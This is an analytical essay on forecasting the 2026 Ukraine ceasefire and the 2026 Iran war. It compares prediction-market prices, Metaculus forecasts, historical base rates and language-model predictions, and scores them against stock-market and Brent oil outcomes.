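The price of a contract on a ten-day ceasefire by the end of the year halved between mid-May and late August, mostly because less time remained. The May prices implied that, without new information, the year-end contract would trade at about 21% by late August and the October contract at 8%. The actual Polymarket prices in late August were 16% and 8%.

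The May prices are weak evidence in any case. People had traded only $3,209 on the whole ladder by then, and $20 on the October contract, so a single small bet could have set the price. By late August the total had reached $1.1 million.

The early-June contracts were more heavily traded, but their prices showed a stranger pattern. They implied a monthly chance of agreement of about 5% in June, 7% from July to October, and 14% in November and December. Past wars give no reason to expect the chance of peace to double in the last two months of a year. Traders may have had a particular diplomatic timetable in mind, or they may have bought the contract with the latest deadline simply because they were hopeful.

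By the autumn, traders thought peace talks were much more likely than a ceasefire. On 23 October they put the chance of talks by 31 December at 81.5% and of a ceasefire by then at only 13.5%, according to Lopez (2026), in *Ukraine Peace Talk Odds Pass 80%*. If a ceasefire could come only after talks, these odds imply a 17% chance of a ceasefire by that date given talks. The odds of talks had risen ten points in a day, so anyone who took talks as a sign of imminent peace would have been far more optimistic than the traders.

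On 5 November, the market price of a Ukraine ceasefire by the end of 2027 fell nine points in a day to about 44% (Mann, 2026, *Ukraine Ceasefire Odds Fall to 44%*). A month later, American, Ukrainian and European officials were still aligning their positions before talks with Russia (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just questioned whether Russia was serious about peace talks (Hyatt, 2026, *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports*).

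### Forecasters without money at stake

Metaculus is a website where people make forecasts for points and reputation instead of money. *Когда закончится война* (Позняковская, 2026) reports that on 29 July 2026, Metaculus users saw a 13% chance of a ceasefire in Ukraine by the end of the year, and their central date for one was 24 November 2027. A month later, Polymarket's price for a ten-day ceasefire by the end of the year was 16%, so the two groups nearly agreed.

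Their questions differed, however. Metaculus counts an agreement to stop fighting for at least 30 days or indefinitely, even if one side breaks it at once. Polymarket's ten-day rule allows a shorter truce, but the truce must hold. The three-day truce in May met neither rule. A popular comment on Metaculus attributed the low forecast to the difficulty of getting both sides to agree to 30 days when earlier truces had collapsed within days.

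The Metaculus forecast can also serve as a check on the constant-chance assumption. If the central date is a median, half of the probability falls in the 483 days after 29 July. At a constant daily rate, the chance of a ceasefire in the remaining 155 days of 2026 would have been

1 − 0.5^(155 ÷ 483) = 20%

The users gave it 13%, so they thought a ceasefire was less likely in the near future than later on.

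These forecasts are easier to compare with history when converted to average monthly chances. By 5 December 2026 the full-scale war had lasted 1,745 days. Earlier that year it had become longer than the First World War (Saradzhyan, 2026).

| Source | Monthly chance of an ending or ceasefire |
|---|---|
| Wars more than a year old (CSIS) | 0.9% |
| Polymarket, 5 November 2026 | 4.0% |
| Metaculus, 29 July 2026 | 4.2% |
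| Wars more than 1,752 days old (Correlates of War) | 5.5% |

Over a year, 0.9% a month adds up to a 10% chance, 4% to 39% and 5.5% to 49%. The traders and the Metaculus users were therefore well above the lower historical figure and a little below the higher one. The historical figures are so far apart partly because they define an ending differently, and the 5.5% also rests on very few wars. Both historical figures count any kind of ending, whereas the two forecasts count only ceasefires.

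### Whether traders overpriced peace

Six of the 2026 contracts in the table had closed by 5 December, and their first listed prices add up to 0.74. If those prices were accurate, about one of the six should have settled at Yes, and one did. These six contracts therefore don't show that traders consistently overestimated the chance of peace.

That one was the three-day truce, which few people would call peace. The other five required more and failed, but that doesn't prove traders were too hopeful. A ceasefire agreement reached by June would also have met the October deadline, so the contracts were mostly bets on the same event. The most expensive of the five cost 30 cents, and even if the prices were right, all five would fail perhaps two times in three. Similarly, if the true chance of a lasting ceasefire had been 45% in both 2025 and 2026, the war would still have had a 30% chance of continuing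 past the end of 2026.

Other conflicts offer a little more evidence. Fan and colleagues looked at 180 contracts that expired in the 90 days before an event and settled at No. Of these, 35 (19%) had closed at 50 cents or more on at least one day. This suggests that traders are prone to expecting events too early, although the sample includes strikes and other events as well as ceasefires.

Some of this would happen even if every price were right. Suppose a contract starts at 20 cents and its price moves smoothly with the news. If 20 cents is a fair price, the contract has a 40% chance of reaching 50 cents at some point, and half of the contracts that reach 50 cents will fail. So 20% of all such contracts would reach 50 cents and then settle at No. Since 80% settle at No in total, a quarter of the failures would have looked more likely than not at some stage. Fair prices that started at about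 16 cents would produce the observed 19%.

The study covers only ceasefires that happened, so its median price of 0.32 a day before a ceasefire doesn't show that traders are too pessimistic.

Settling the question would require data from many more wars. Suppose traders price ceasefires at 30% when the true chance is 20%. In 20 independent cases, they would expect six ceasefires and the true rate would produce about four, but even if 30% were correct, chance could easily produce anywhere from two to ten. With about 80 independent cases, a ten-point gap would reach the usual standard of statistical significance only about half the time. Fan and colleagues' collection of ladders covers 45 separate conflicts or storylines, only some of which concern ceasefires.

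The evidence is therefore too thin to justify lowering every ceasefire price by a fixed amount. A forecaster has better reason to adjust a particular price if the contract counts a three-day truce as a ceasefire, if only a few dollars have been traded, or if the prices imply a monthly chance that rises sharply for no known reason. In the first month of a war, about 26% is a reasonable starting point for the monthly chance that it ends. For a war that has lasted more than a year, a price that implies much more than 5% a month needs a specific explanation, such as a draft agreement that both sides have accepted.

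## The 2026 Iran war, forecast step by step

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on Saturday 28 February 2026. By 5 December the war was 280 days old, and Iran was still attacking tankers in the Strait of Hormuz after several truces. A forecaster can test the methods on this war, provided each forecast uses only what people knew on its date. The Brier score measures each forecast's error, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a wrong forecast made with complete certainty. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

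### 2 March: the historical tables

Most investors could not trade US stocks on the news until Monday 2 March. Many professionals expected a short war and a quick recovery because earlier shocks had gone that way. Adinolfi writes that Deutsche Bank's table of those shocks became "a kind of playbook". In that table, the S&P 500 took an average of 16 days to reach its low.

Smith's list gives probabilities for the same day. The index recovered within 30 calendar days in 65% of his episodes and within 60 days in 85%. But this war threatened the world's most important oil route, so a forecaster had reason to think a large fall was more likely than usual. Raising the chance of a fall of 5% or more to 50%, as in the earlier example, lowers the chance of recovery within 30 days to 54% and within 60 days to 71%. The 60-day figure is 71% because the index had recovered by then in three of the seven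 episodes with large falls and in all nineteen others.

| Forecast on 2 March | Smith's list | Adjusted for oil | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery within 30 days | 65% | 54% | No |
| Recovery within 60 days | 85% | 71% | Yes |
| Average Brier score | 0.23 | 0.19 | |

*Recovery is counted as Smith counts it, ignoring any rise before the first dip.*

The adjustment improved the score a little, but anyone choosing that 50% today knows how March turned out. The earlier estimate of a 20% chance that stocks would be down more than 10% after three months scores 0.04, because they were not down that much. Both outcomes come from the same war, so the scores are a check on the arithmetic more than on the method.

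The brokers' averages predicted the recovery time better than the size of the fall. The S&P 500 fell 7.8% from its pre-war close, compared with averages of 4.4% on Smith's list and 6.0% on Bogdanova's, and only four of Smith's 26 episodes had deeper falls. The index recovered in 30 trading days, close to Bogdanova's average of 28. This was partly luck, since half of her episodes recovered in about 14 trading days or less.

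Goldman Sachs came closest to predicting how far the index would fall. Its moderate case put the index at 6,300, and the lowest close was 6,343.72. Its severe case assumed a 60-day disruption of the strait and oil at $145, and put the index at 5,400. The disruption lasted far longer than 60 days, but oil stayed below $145 and the index stayed above 5,400, so a forecast based only on the length of the closure would have predicted much too large a fall.

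### 30 March: when the usual recovery looked broken

Stocks reached their low on Monday 30 March, the 21st trading day of the war. They rose that morning on President Trump's comments about negotiations, then lost the gain. The VIX, which measures the volatility implied by options on the S&P 500, closed above 30. Deutsche Bank's strategists found that funds that trade by fixed rules had cut their shareholdings below neutral for the first time since July. The funds therefore had less left to sell and more to buy back if prices rose, but the strategists thought the funds could still sell more.

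The index had to rise 8.4% to regain its pre-war close of about 6,880. With annual volatility of 30%, the no-drift formula gives a 15% chance of that happening within nine trading days (by 13 April) and a 34% chance within twenty (by 28 April). Counting only closing prices lowers these chances to about 10% and 28%.

Nine of Smith's episodes had not yet recovered by the same day of the war, if his Ukraine figure is converted to calendar days. Five of the nine were large falls.

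| Recovered by | Formula, closing prices | All nine episodes | Five large falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | 10% | 4 of 9 (44%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 28 April | 28% | 5 of 9 (56%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The middle column looks encouraging only because it includes the small falls. All four recovered by the later date, but only one large fall did, the one over Ukraine. The index is down almost 8%, so the last column is the better match, though five cases are weak evidence on their own. Giving the formula the weight of ten more episodes, as before, produces final forecasts of 14% and 25%.

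The index regained its pre-war close on 13 April, so the forecasts score 0.74 and 0.56, far worse than a coin toss. But one recovery isn't enough to show that the true chance was higher, because something with a 14% chance happens about one time in seven. Judging the method from 30 March is also unfair, because that day was identifiable as the low only in hindsight. The same nine-day forecast made one trading day earlier would have expired on 10 April, when the index was still about 1% below its pre-war close, and a low probability would have scored well. A proper test would score a forecast for every day of every war.

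The formula assumes many small moves, each as likely to be up as down, but in a war a single announcement can move prices several percent overnight. On 30 March the most important possible announcement was a ceasefire, and the prices of event contracts gave an estimate of how likely it was.

### Two starting points for one recovery

CommBank's *US stocks rally, returning to where they were before the US-Iran war* (2026) gives the close on 13 April as 6,886.24, still 1.3% below the record set in January. Two days later the index closed at 7,022.95, a new record, according to PBS's *Wall Street hits record as S&P 500 continues 2-week rally* (2026). The choice of starting point changes every figure:

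| Starting price | Drawdown | Date regained | Time from the start | Time from the low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve of the war, about 6,880 | 7.8% | 13 April | 45 calendar days (30 trading days) | 9 trading days |
| January record, about 6,980 | 9.1% | 15 April | at least 74 calendar days | 11 trading days |

Press reports mixed two baselines, the January record and the eve of the war. Chase describes a 9.1% decline, a return to "preconflict levels" in 11 sessions, and an episode that lasted six weeks in all. The 9.1% and the 11 sessions fit the January record, while the six weeks fit the eve of the war. A historical table that used Chase's figures would show a deeper fall than Smith's method would give, and a recovery time that excludes the days when prices were falling.

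The January starting point would make sense if fear of war had already been pushing share prices down. The index fell about 1.4% between its record and 27 February, while traders on Polymarket were raising the odds of a strike. But worries about artificial intelligence were also hurting software shares in those weeks, so fear of war can't explain the whole fall.

### Oil from $72 to $120 and back

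Brent closed at about $72 on the eve of the war. Iran's attacks then nearly stopped traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried some 15 million barrels of oil a day. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) reports that recorded transits fell by 96% between February and March, to fewer than three ships a day.

The world uses about 100 million barrels of oil a day. Under the simple formula, with elasticities of 0.10 and 0.05, a 15% loss of supply doubles the price to about $145. But Saudi and Emirati pipelines that bypass the strait carried about 2 million barrels a day more than before, and the emergency release that Baumeister and colleagues describe added about 3.3 million a day. These reduce the net loss to 9.7%, which implies a 65% price rise, to about $120.

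Brent did reach almost $120 in March, but the match makes the formula look better than it is. The price stayed near that level only briefly, and nobody on 2 March knew how large the emergency release would be or how long the strait would stay shut. China also responded to the closure by cutting its crude imports and refinery output, and an average elasticity may not capture that response.

| Date in 2026 | Brent | Oil leaving the Gulf |
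|---|---|---|
| 27 February | about $72 | 15–16 million barrels a day |
| March | peak of almost $120 | fewer than three ships a day through Hormuz |
| 15 April | $94.93 | strait still mostly blocked |
| Late June | about $75 | more than 60 ships through Hormuz on 24 June |
| Late September | about $100 | 6 million barrels a day or more through Hormuz |
| October | peak above $110 | Gulf crude exports almost back to normal |
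| November | $95.66 on the 30th | about 13 million barrels a day |

ABC News' *Gulf nations have found ways to keep oil flowing* (2026) describes how exporters restored the flow. Saudi Arabia first sent oil through its East-West pipeline to the Red Sea port of Yanbu. In May, shipowners began using a route through the Strait of Hormuz near the coast of Oman, under American supervision. Their tankers crossed at night with location systems and mobile phones switched off, then transferred their oil to other tankers waiting outside the strait. In July the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, declared a blockade on Saudi oil, so Saudi Arabia sent cargoes for Asia north to the Mediterranean and then around Africa. In September an attack shut the East-West pipeline, and the Saudis joined the night convoys through Hormuz.

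By the autumn, a supply shortage alone could not explain the movements in oil prices. Gulf crude exports had almost completely recovered in October, according to Naharnet's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast but the situation is fragile* (2026), yet Brent passed $110 that month. In November, exports fell back to about 80% of their pre-war level, but Brent lost almost 19%. AsiaOne attributes the October high to fears that the war would escalate.

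The formula roughly estimates how much of the price was due to fear. In November about 2.5 million barrels a day were missing, which would justify a rise of 17%, to $85. Brent stood at $93 on 4 December, leaving about $8 for the risk of further attacks and everything else the formula omits, such as the need to refill empty tanks. In October, when almost no oil was missing, the same calculation leaves more than $35. The exact figures are unreliable, but the gap between the two months is large.

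Spot Brent dipped below its February average on 2 July, which counts as a recovery under the strict definition, but it climbed back above $100 within weeks. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the July return to the pre-war price without helping an airline that was buying fuel for the autumn.

Headline prices can also mislead when one futures contract replaces another. On 30 November the January contract settled at $95.66 on its last day of trading, and the February contract at $90.44. The next day February became the nearest month and settled at $94.79, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026). The headline price fell 1%, but the February contract rose 4.8%. A forecasting question with a threshold such as $92 should therefore name the contract month.

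### The April truce

The US–Iran ceasefire was announced on 7 April, 38 days into the war. The day before, traders put the chance of a ceasefire by 7 April at 1%, by 15 April at 6% and by 30 April at 18%, according to *Current Ceasefire Negotiations* (Miller, 2026).

The 1% scores 0.98, close to the worst possible. Splitting the logarithmic score as Fan and colleagues do shows where the error lay:

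log₂(0.01) = log₂(0.18) + log₂(0.01 ÷ 0.18), or −6.64 = −2.47 − 4.17

Almost two-thirds of the penalty was for the date. The three prices imply a 0.6% to 1% chance on each day in April, so traders saw hardly any difference between one day and the next. But Trump had set 7 April as his deadline for Iran to reopen the strait, and threatened to destroy its power plants and bridges if it refused. Such a deadline makes both a deal and an escalation more likely on that day than in an ordinary week.

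Commentary on these contracts mistook the passing of time for news. Miller contrasts the 1% with 12% a week earlier and attributes the fall to continuing talks. But if the daily chance of the event stays constant, a contract worth 12% with eight days left is worth between 1% and 2% with one day left, so the fall could have happened without any news. In the previous week, which ended on 1 April, the contract fell from 28% to 8%, which Miller (2026), in *Market Insights on Ceasefire Probabilities Between the US and Iran*, calls a sign of declining confidence. The passing of time alone would have lowered it to 14%, so only about six of the 20 points reflected a real loss of confidence.

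The market's odds of a ceasefire had changed little by the final hours. Stocktwits' *Four Accounts Win $600,000 On US-Iran Ceasefire* (2026) reports that four new accounts bought at prices implying a 2.9% to 10.3% chance on the day of the ceasefire. Other traders could have learned little from those prices about whatever the buyers knew.

Past wars would have been an even worse guide to the truce than the 18% probability for the rest of April, which was itself too low. After the first month, about 3.7% of the wars in the CSIS figures end each month, and many of those end without a ceasefire.

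Language models did reasonably well on this question. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked several of them during March how the war would end. Their early answers favoured a diplomatic settlement, and their later answers favoured a stalemate that hurt both sides. GPT-5.4 predicted a "messy, indirect, negotiated ceasefire". One estimate was that it would take two to eight weeks to get from intense combat to a ceasefire framework, and the truce came after five and a half. A range that wide is easier to get right than a specific date, but it was more useful than a market price of 1%.

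What the models called a stalemate also describes the months that followed. Talks in Islamabad failed on 12 April, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran the next day. On 30 April, three weeks into the truce, Brent touched $126 during trading, higher than at any time in March. Traders did not confuse the truce with peace. A contract on a permanent peace deal by 30 April cost 1 cent, according to Orrery's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?*

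On 8 April, the base rate of 3.7% a month implied about a 26% chance that the war would end by 5 December. A forecaster who relied instead on the truce, and on the finding that about six in ten peace agreements last, would have put the chance as high as 60%. The war did not end by then, so the forecasts' Brier scores are 0.07 and 0.36, where lower is better. The base rate had greatly underestimated the chance of a truce, but it was much more accurate about the end of the war.

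### The June memorandum and the fighting after it

On 14 June the two governments announced a tentative deal to extend the ceasefire and reopen the strait. The next day the S&P 500 rose 1.7% and Brent fell 4.8% to $83.17, according to ABC News' *Stocks leap worldwide, and oil prices drop* (2026). The presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June that left Iran's nuclear programme to 60 days of further talks. By late June Brent was at about $75.

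That price can be turned into a rough probability. Suppose oil would be worth $70 if the agreement held and $100 if it collapsed, which is about what it cost in April and May when the strait was mostly blocked. Then

75 = p × 100 + (1 − p) × 70

and p, the chance of a collapse, is 17%. If a collapse would mean only $90, it is 25%. About four in ten peace agreements have broken down, some of them only after years, and this one had settled less than most. A forecaster therefore had grounds to expect a higher oil price than the market did. Rystad Energy's *Bumpy road* (2026), published on 26 June, called the memorandum the start of a diplomatic process and "not the end of the crisis".

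The agreement was already failing. On 24 June more than 60 ships passed through Hormuz, the most in one day since the war began. Iran then fired on a ship using the Omani route, the United States struck targets in Iran, and Iran attacked Bahrain and Kuwait. Both sides again agreed to stop fighting, but it resumed on 8 July, and the United States reimposed its blockade on 14 July.

### Sentinel's forecasts of traffic through Hormuz

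In the last days of June, after the new truce, the forecasting group Sentinel estimated the probability that shipping through the strait would be above half its pre-war level, defined as a seven-day average of more than 52 transits. Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026) gives 43% for 15 July, with individual forecasts ranging from 30% to 62%, and 71% for 15 October, with a range of 60% to 80%. A single day above 52, such as 24 June with 60 ships, was not enough to meet the threshold.

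Traffic can pass 52 ships in July and then drop again, so these two questions do not form a deadline ladder. This means the 28-point difference is not the chance that traffic recovers between the two dates, and it can't be converted into a hazard rate.

The answer for 15 July was almost certainly No. World Oil's *Hormuz oil tanker traffic persists along Oman route as conflict escalates* (2026) reported on 10 July that only a limited number of tankers were crossing, and the blockade returned the day before the deadline. If so, the 43% forecast scores 0.18, a little better than a coin toss. It looks somewhat optimistic, since the forecasters knew that a truce had just broken down and been patched up within days. They had taken the busy Wednesday as proof that a recovery was possible.

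October is harder to score. By 19 September, American forces said they had helped 2,000 ships across in "the past couple of months". If that means 60 days, the average is about 33 a day, well short of 52, although the count leaves out ships that crossed without help. The official figures also need some caution, because the same forces claimed a billion barrels of oil in that period, or 17 million a day, while analysts put the flow at about 6 million. Gulf crude exports almost recovered in October, but that doesn't establish how many ships crossed, because oil tankers are only part of the traffic and one supertanker can carry as much as several smaller ships. Many vessels also crossed with their location systems off, so a count from public tracking data could give No when the true number would give Yes.

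| Answer for 15 October | Score for 71% | Average for both forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| No | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Sentinel's forecasters did either clearly better or clearly worse than chance, depending on how one counts ships that were trying to avoid detection. For anyone interested in prices, a question about how much oil was leaving the Gulf would have been more useful.

### Why stocks recovered and oil did not

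Hopes of peace, which many reports in April credited for the stock rally, clearly mattered on some days, but something other than the war was also helping stocks. On 15 June stocks rose and oil fell, as expected on news of a deal. On 13 April, however, both rose, just after talks had failed and the blockade had begun. Brent gained 4.4% to $99.36, and the S&P 500 completed its recovery. Stocks did climb during the day as oil came down from almost $104, but oil traders still ended the day more worried than on the previous Friday, while stock investors ended it less worried.

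Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street is the biggest winner of the Iran war*, thinks investors had learned from experience to buy whenever Trump escalated a conflict, because he usually backed down. Nine of the ten best days for the S&P 500 in his second term followed signs of de-escalation. Someone invested on only those ten days would have gained 35%, compared with about 13% for the index. The 35% gain is weak evidence, since the ten best days of any period return more than the period as a whole, and someone who buys every dip is also invested on the bad days. The habit may explain why the rebound was fast, but not why the rebound differed so much between countries, since investors everywhere were reading the same headlines.

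Higher expected profits explain more. According to Chase, the S&P 500 traded at more than 23 times the profits expected over the next year at the end of 2025, and at less than 21 times by late April. One would expect a lower multiple with oil near $100 and bond yields up. But the index was slightly higher than at the start of the year, so expected profits must have risen by about 10%. Had they stayed the same, the lower multiple would have left the index down about 9% for the year, roughly where it was on 30 March.

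Two details weaken this account but don't overturn it. The "next year" covered by the profit forecasts had moved forward by almost four months, which raises expected profits whenever they are growing, even if no analyst has become more optimistic. And companies' good first-quarter results came too late to have caused the recovery. Chase reports that 83% of the companies that had reported by 24 April beat forecasts, against a five-year average of 78%, but only a quarter of companies had reported by then, nearly all after the index had regained its pre-war level. On 13 April, investors had only a forecast of strong profits. Morgan Stanley's Mike Wilson had told clients the day before that profit growth was speeding up as the oil shock arrived.

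The best test of what drove the rally is to compare countries. By 22 April stock markets in South Korea and Taiwan were at records, while those in Europe and Japan were still well below their pre-war peaks. All four import most of their oil. South Korea looked especially exposed. In Veetil and Vemmarath's model, which leaves out emergency stocks and pipelines, it loses production worth about 10% of its GDP if Hormuz stays closed for long. If hopes of cheap oil had driven the rally, Europe and Japan should have shared in it fully. South Korea and Taiwan, like the United States, have large technology companies that were profiting from spending on artificial intelligence. Chase says Europe lagged partly because it lacks such companies, although European shares had also been expensive before the war. Four markets are too few to separate the two causes, but the differences between them are evidence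 against the idea that investors everywhere had stopped worrying about the war.

So the American recovery was partly a coincidence. Stocks would probably have fallen further, or taken longer to recover, if the war had begun in a year of weak profits. A list of wars that gives only the 45-day recovery time for 2026 won't show how much technology companies contributed to the recovery.

Oil prices had no such support. A share's value depends on many years of profits, so one bad year reduces it only a little, but the nearest oil contract is for delivery next month. In December, shipping a barrel from the Gulf to Asia still cost as much as $37, more than five times the pre-war rate, according to Naharnet. Global oil inventories had also fallen, and the US emergency stockpile was at its lowest since August 1982.

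High prices had, however, reduced demand. Naharnet reports that on 20 November the International Energy Agency expected supply to exceed demand in the last three months of 2026, for the first time since the fighting started. Oil can stay 30% above its pre-war price during a surplus if buyers fear that the next attack will end the surplus. *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (Pan, 2026) quotes analysts at the bank ING who expected that fear to persist but thought much higher prices unlikely, because oil was still flowing and the surplus would probably grow in 2027.

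### The position in early December

Brent reached $96.20 during trading on 2 December, after Iran reported that mines had set two more tankers on fire (EconoTimes' *Brent Rises Above $96 as Iran's Revolutionary Guards Report More Tanker Fires* (2026)). It was back at $93 two days later, when US data showed rising inventories of crude and fuel, according to AsiaOne's *Oil inches up after more than 2% drop* (2026).

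All-out fighting had died down, but the United States and Iran were still exchanging occasional strikes. At least 33 vessels were hit in November. On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer saw a need for an agreement with Iran. Israel had asked for permission to strike Iran again, and his administration had so far refused. Because of the blockade, Iran had used up the oil it kept in tankers off Malaysia and Singapore, and its oil income was due to reach zero by mid-December. Hamidreza Azizi, who studies Iran at the International Crisis Group, thought the American government was counting on that pressure to win concessions, and that Iran might prefer to escalate before its position weakened further.

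Based on past wars, a war of this age has about a one-in-ten chance of ending within three months. Iran's loss of income is a reason to adjust that figure, but it could lead to either a settlement or a larger war, so it widens the range of possible oil prices more than it shifts the middle of that range. If annual volatility is 40%, the no-drift formula gives Brent a 21% chance of touching its pre-war price of $72 within three months. If volatility is 60%, that chance rises to 41%, and Brent has the same chance of touching $119.
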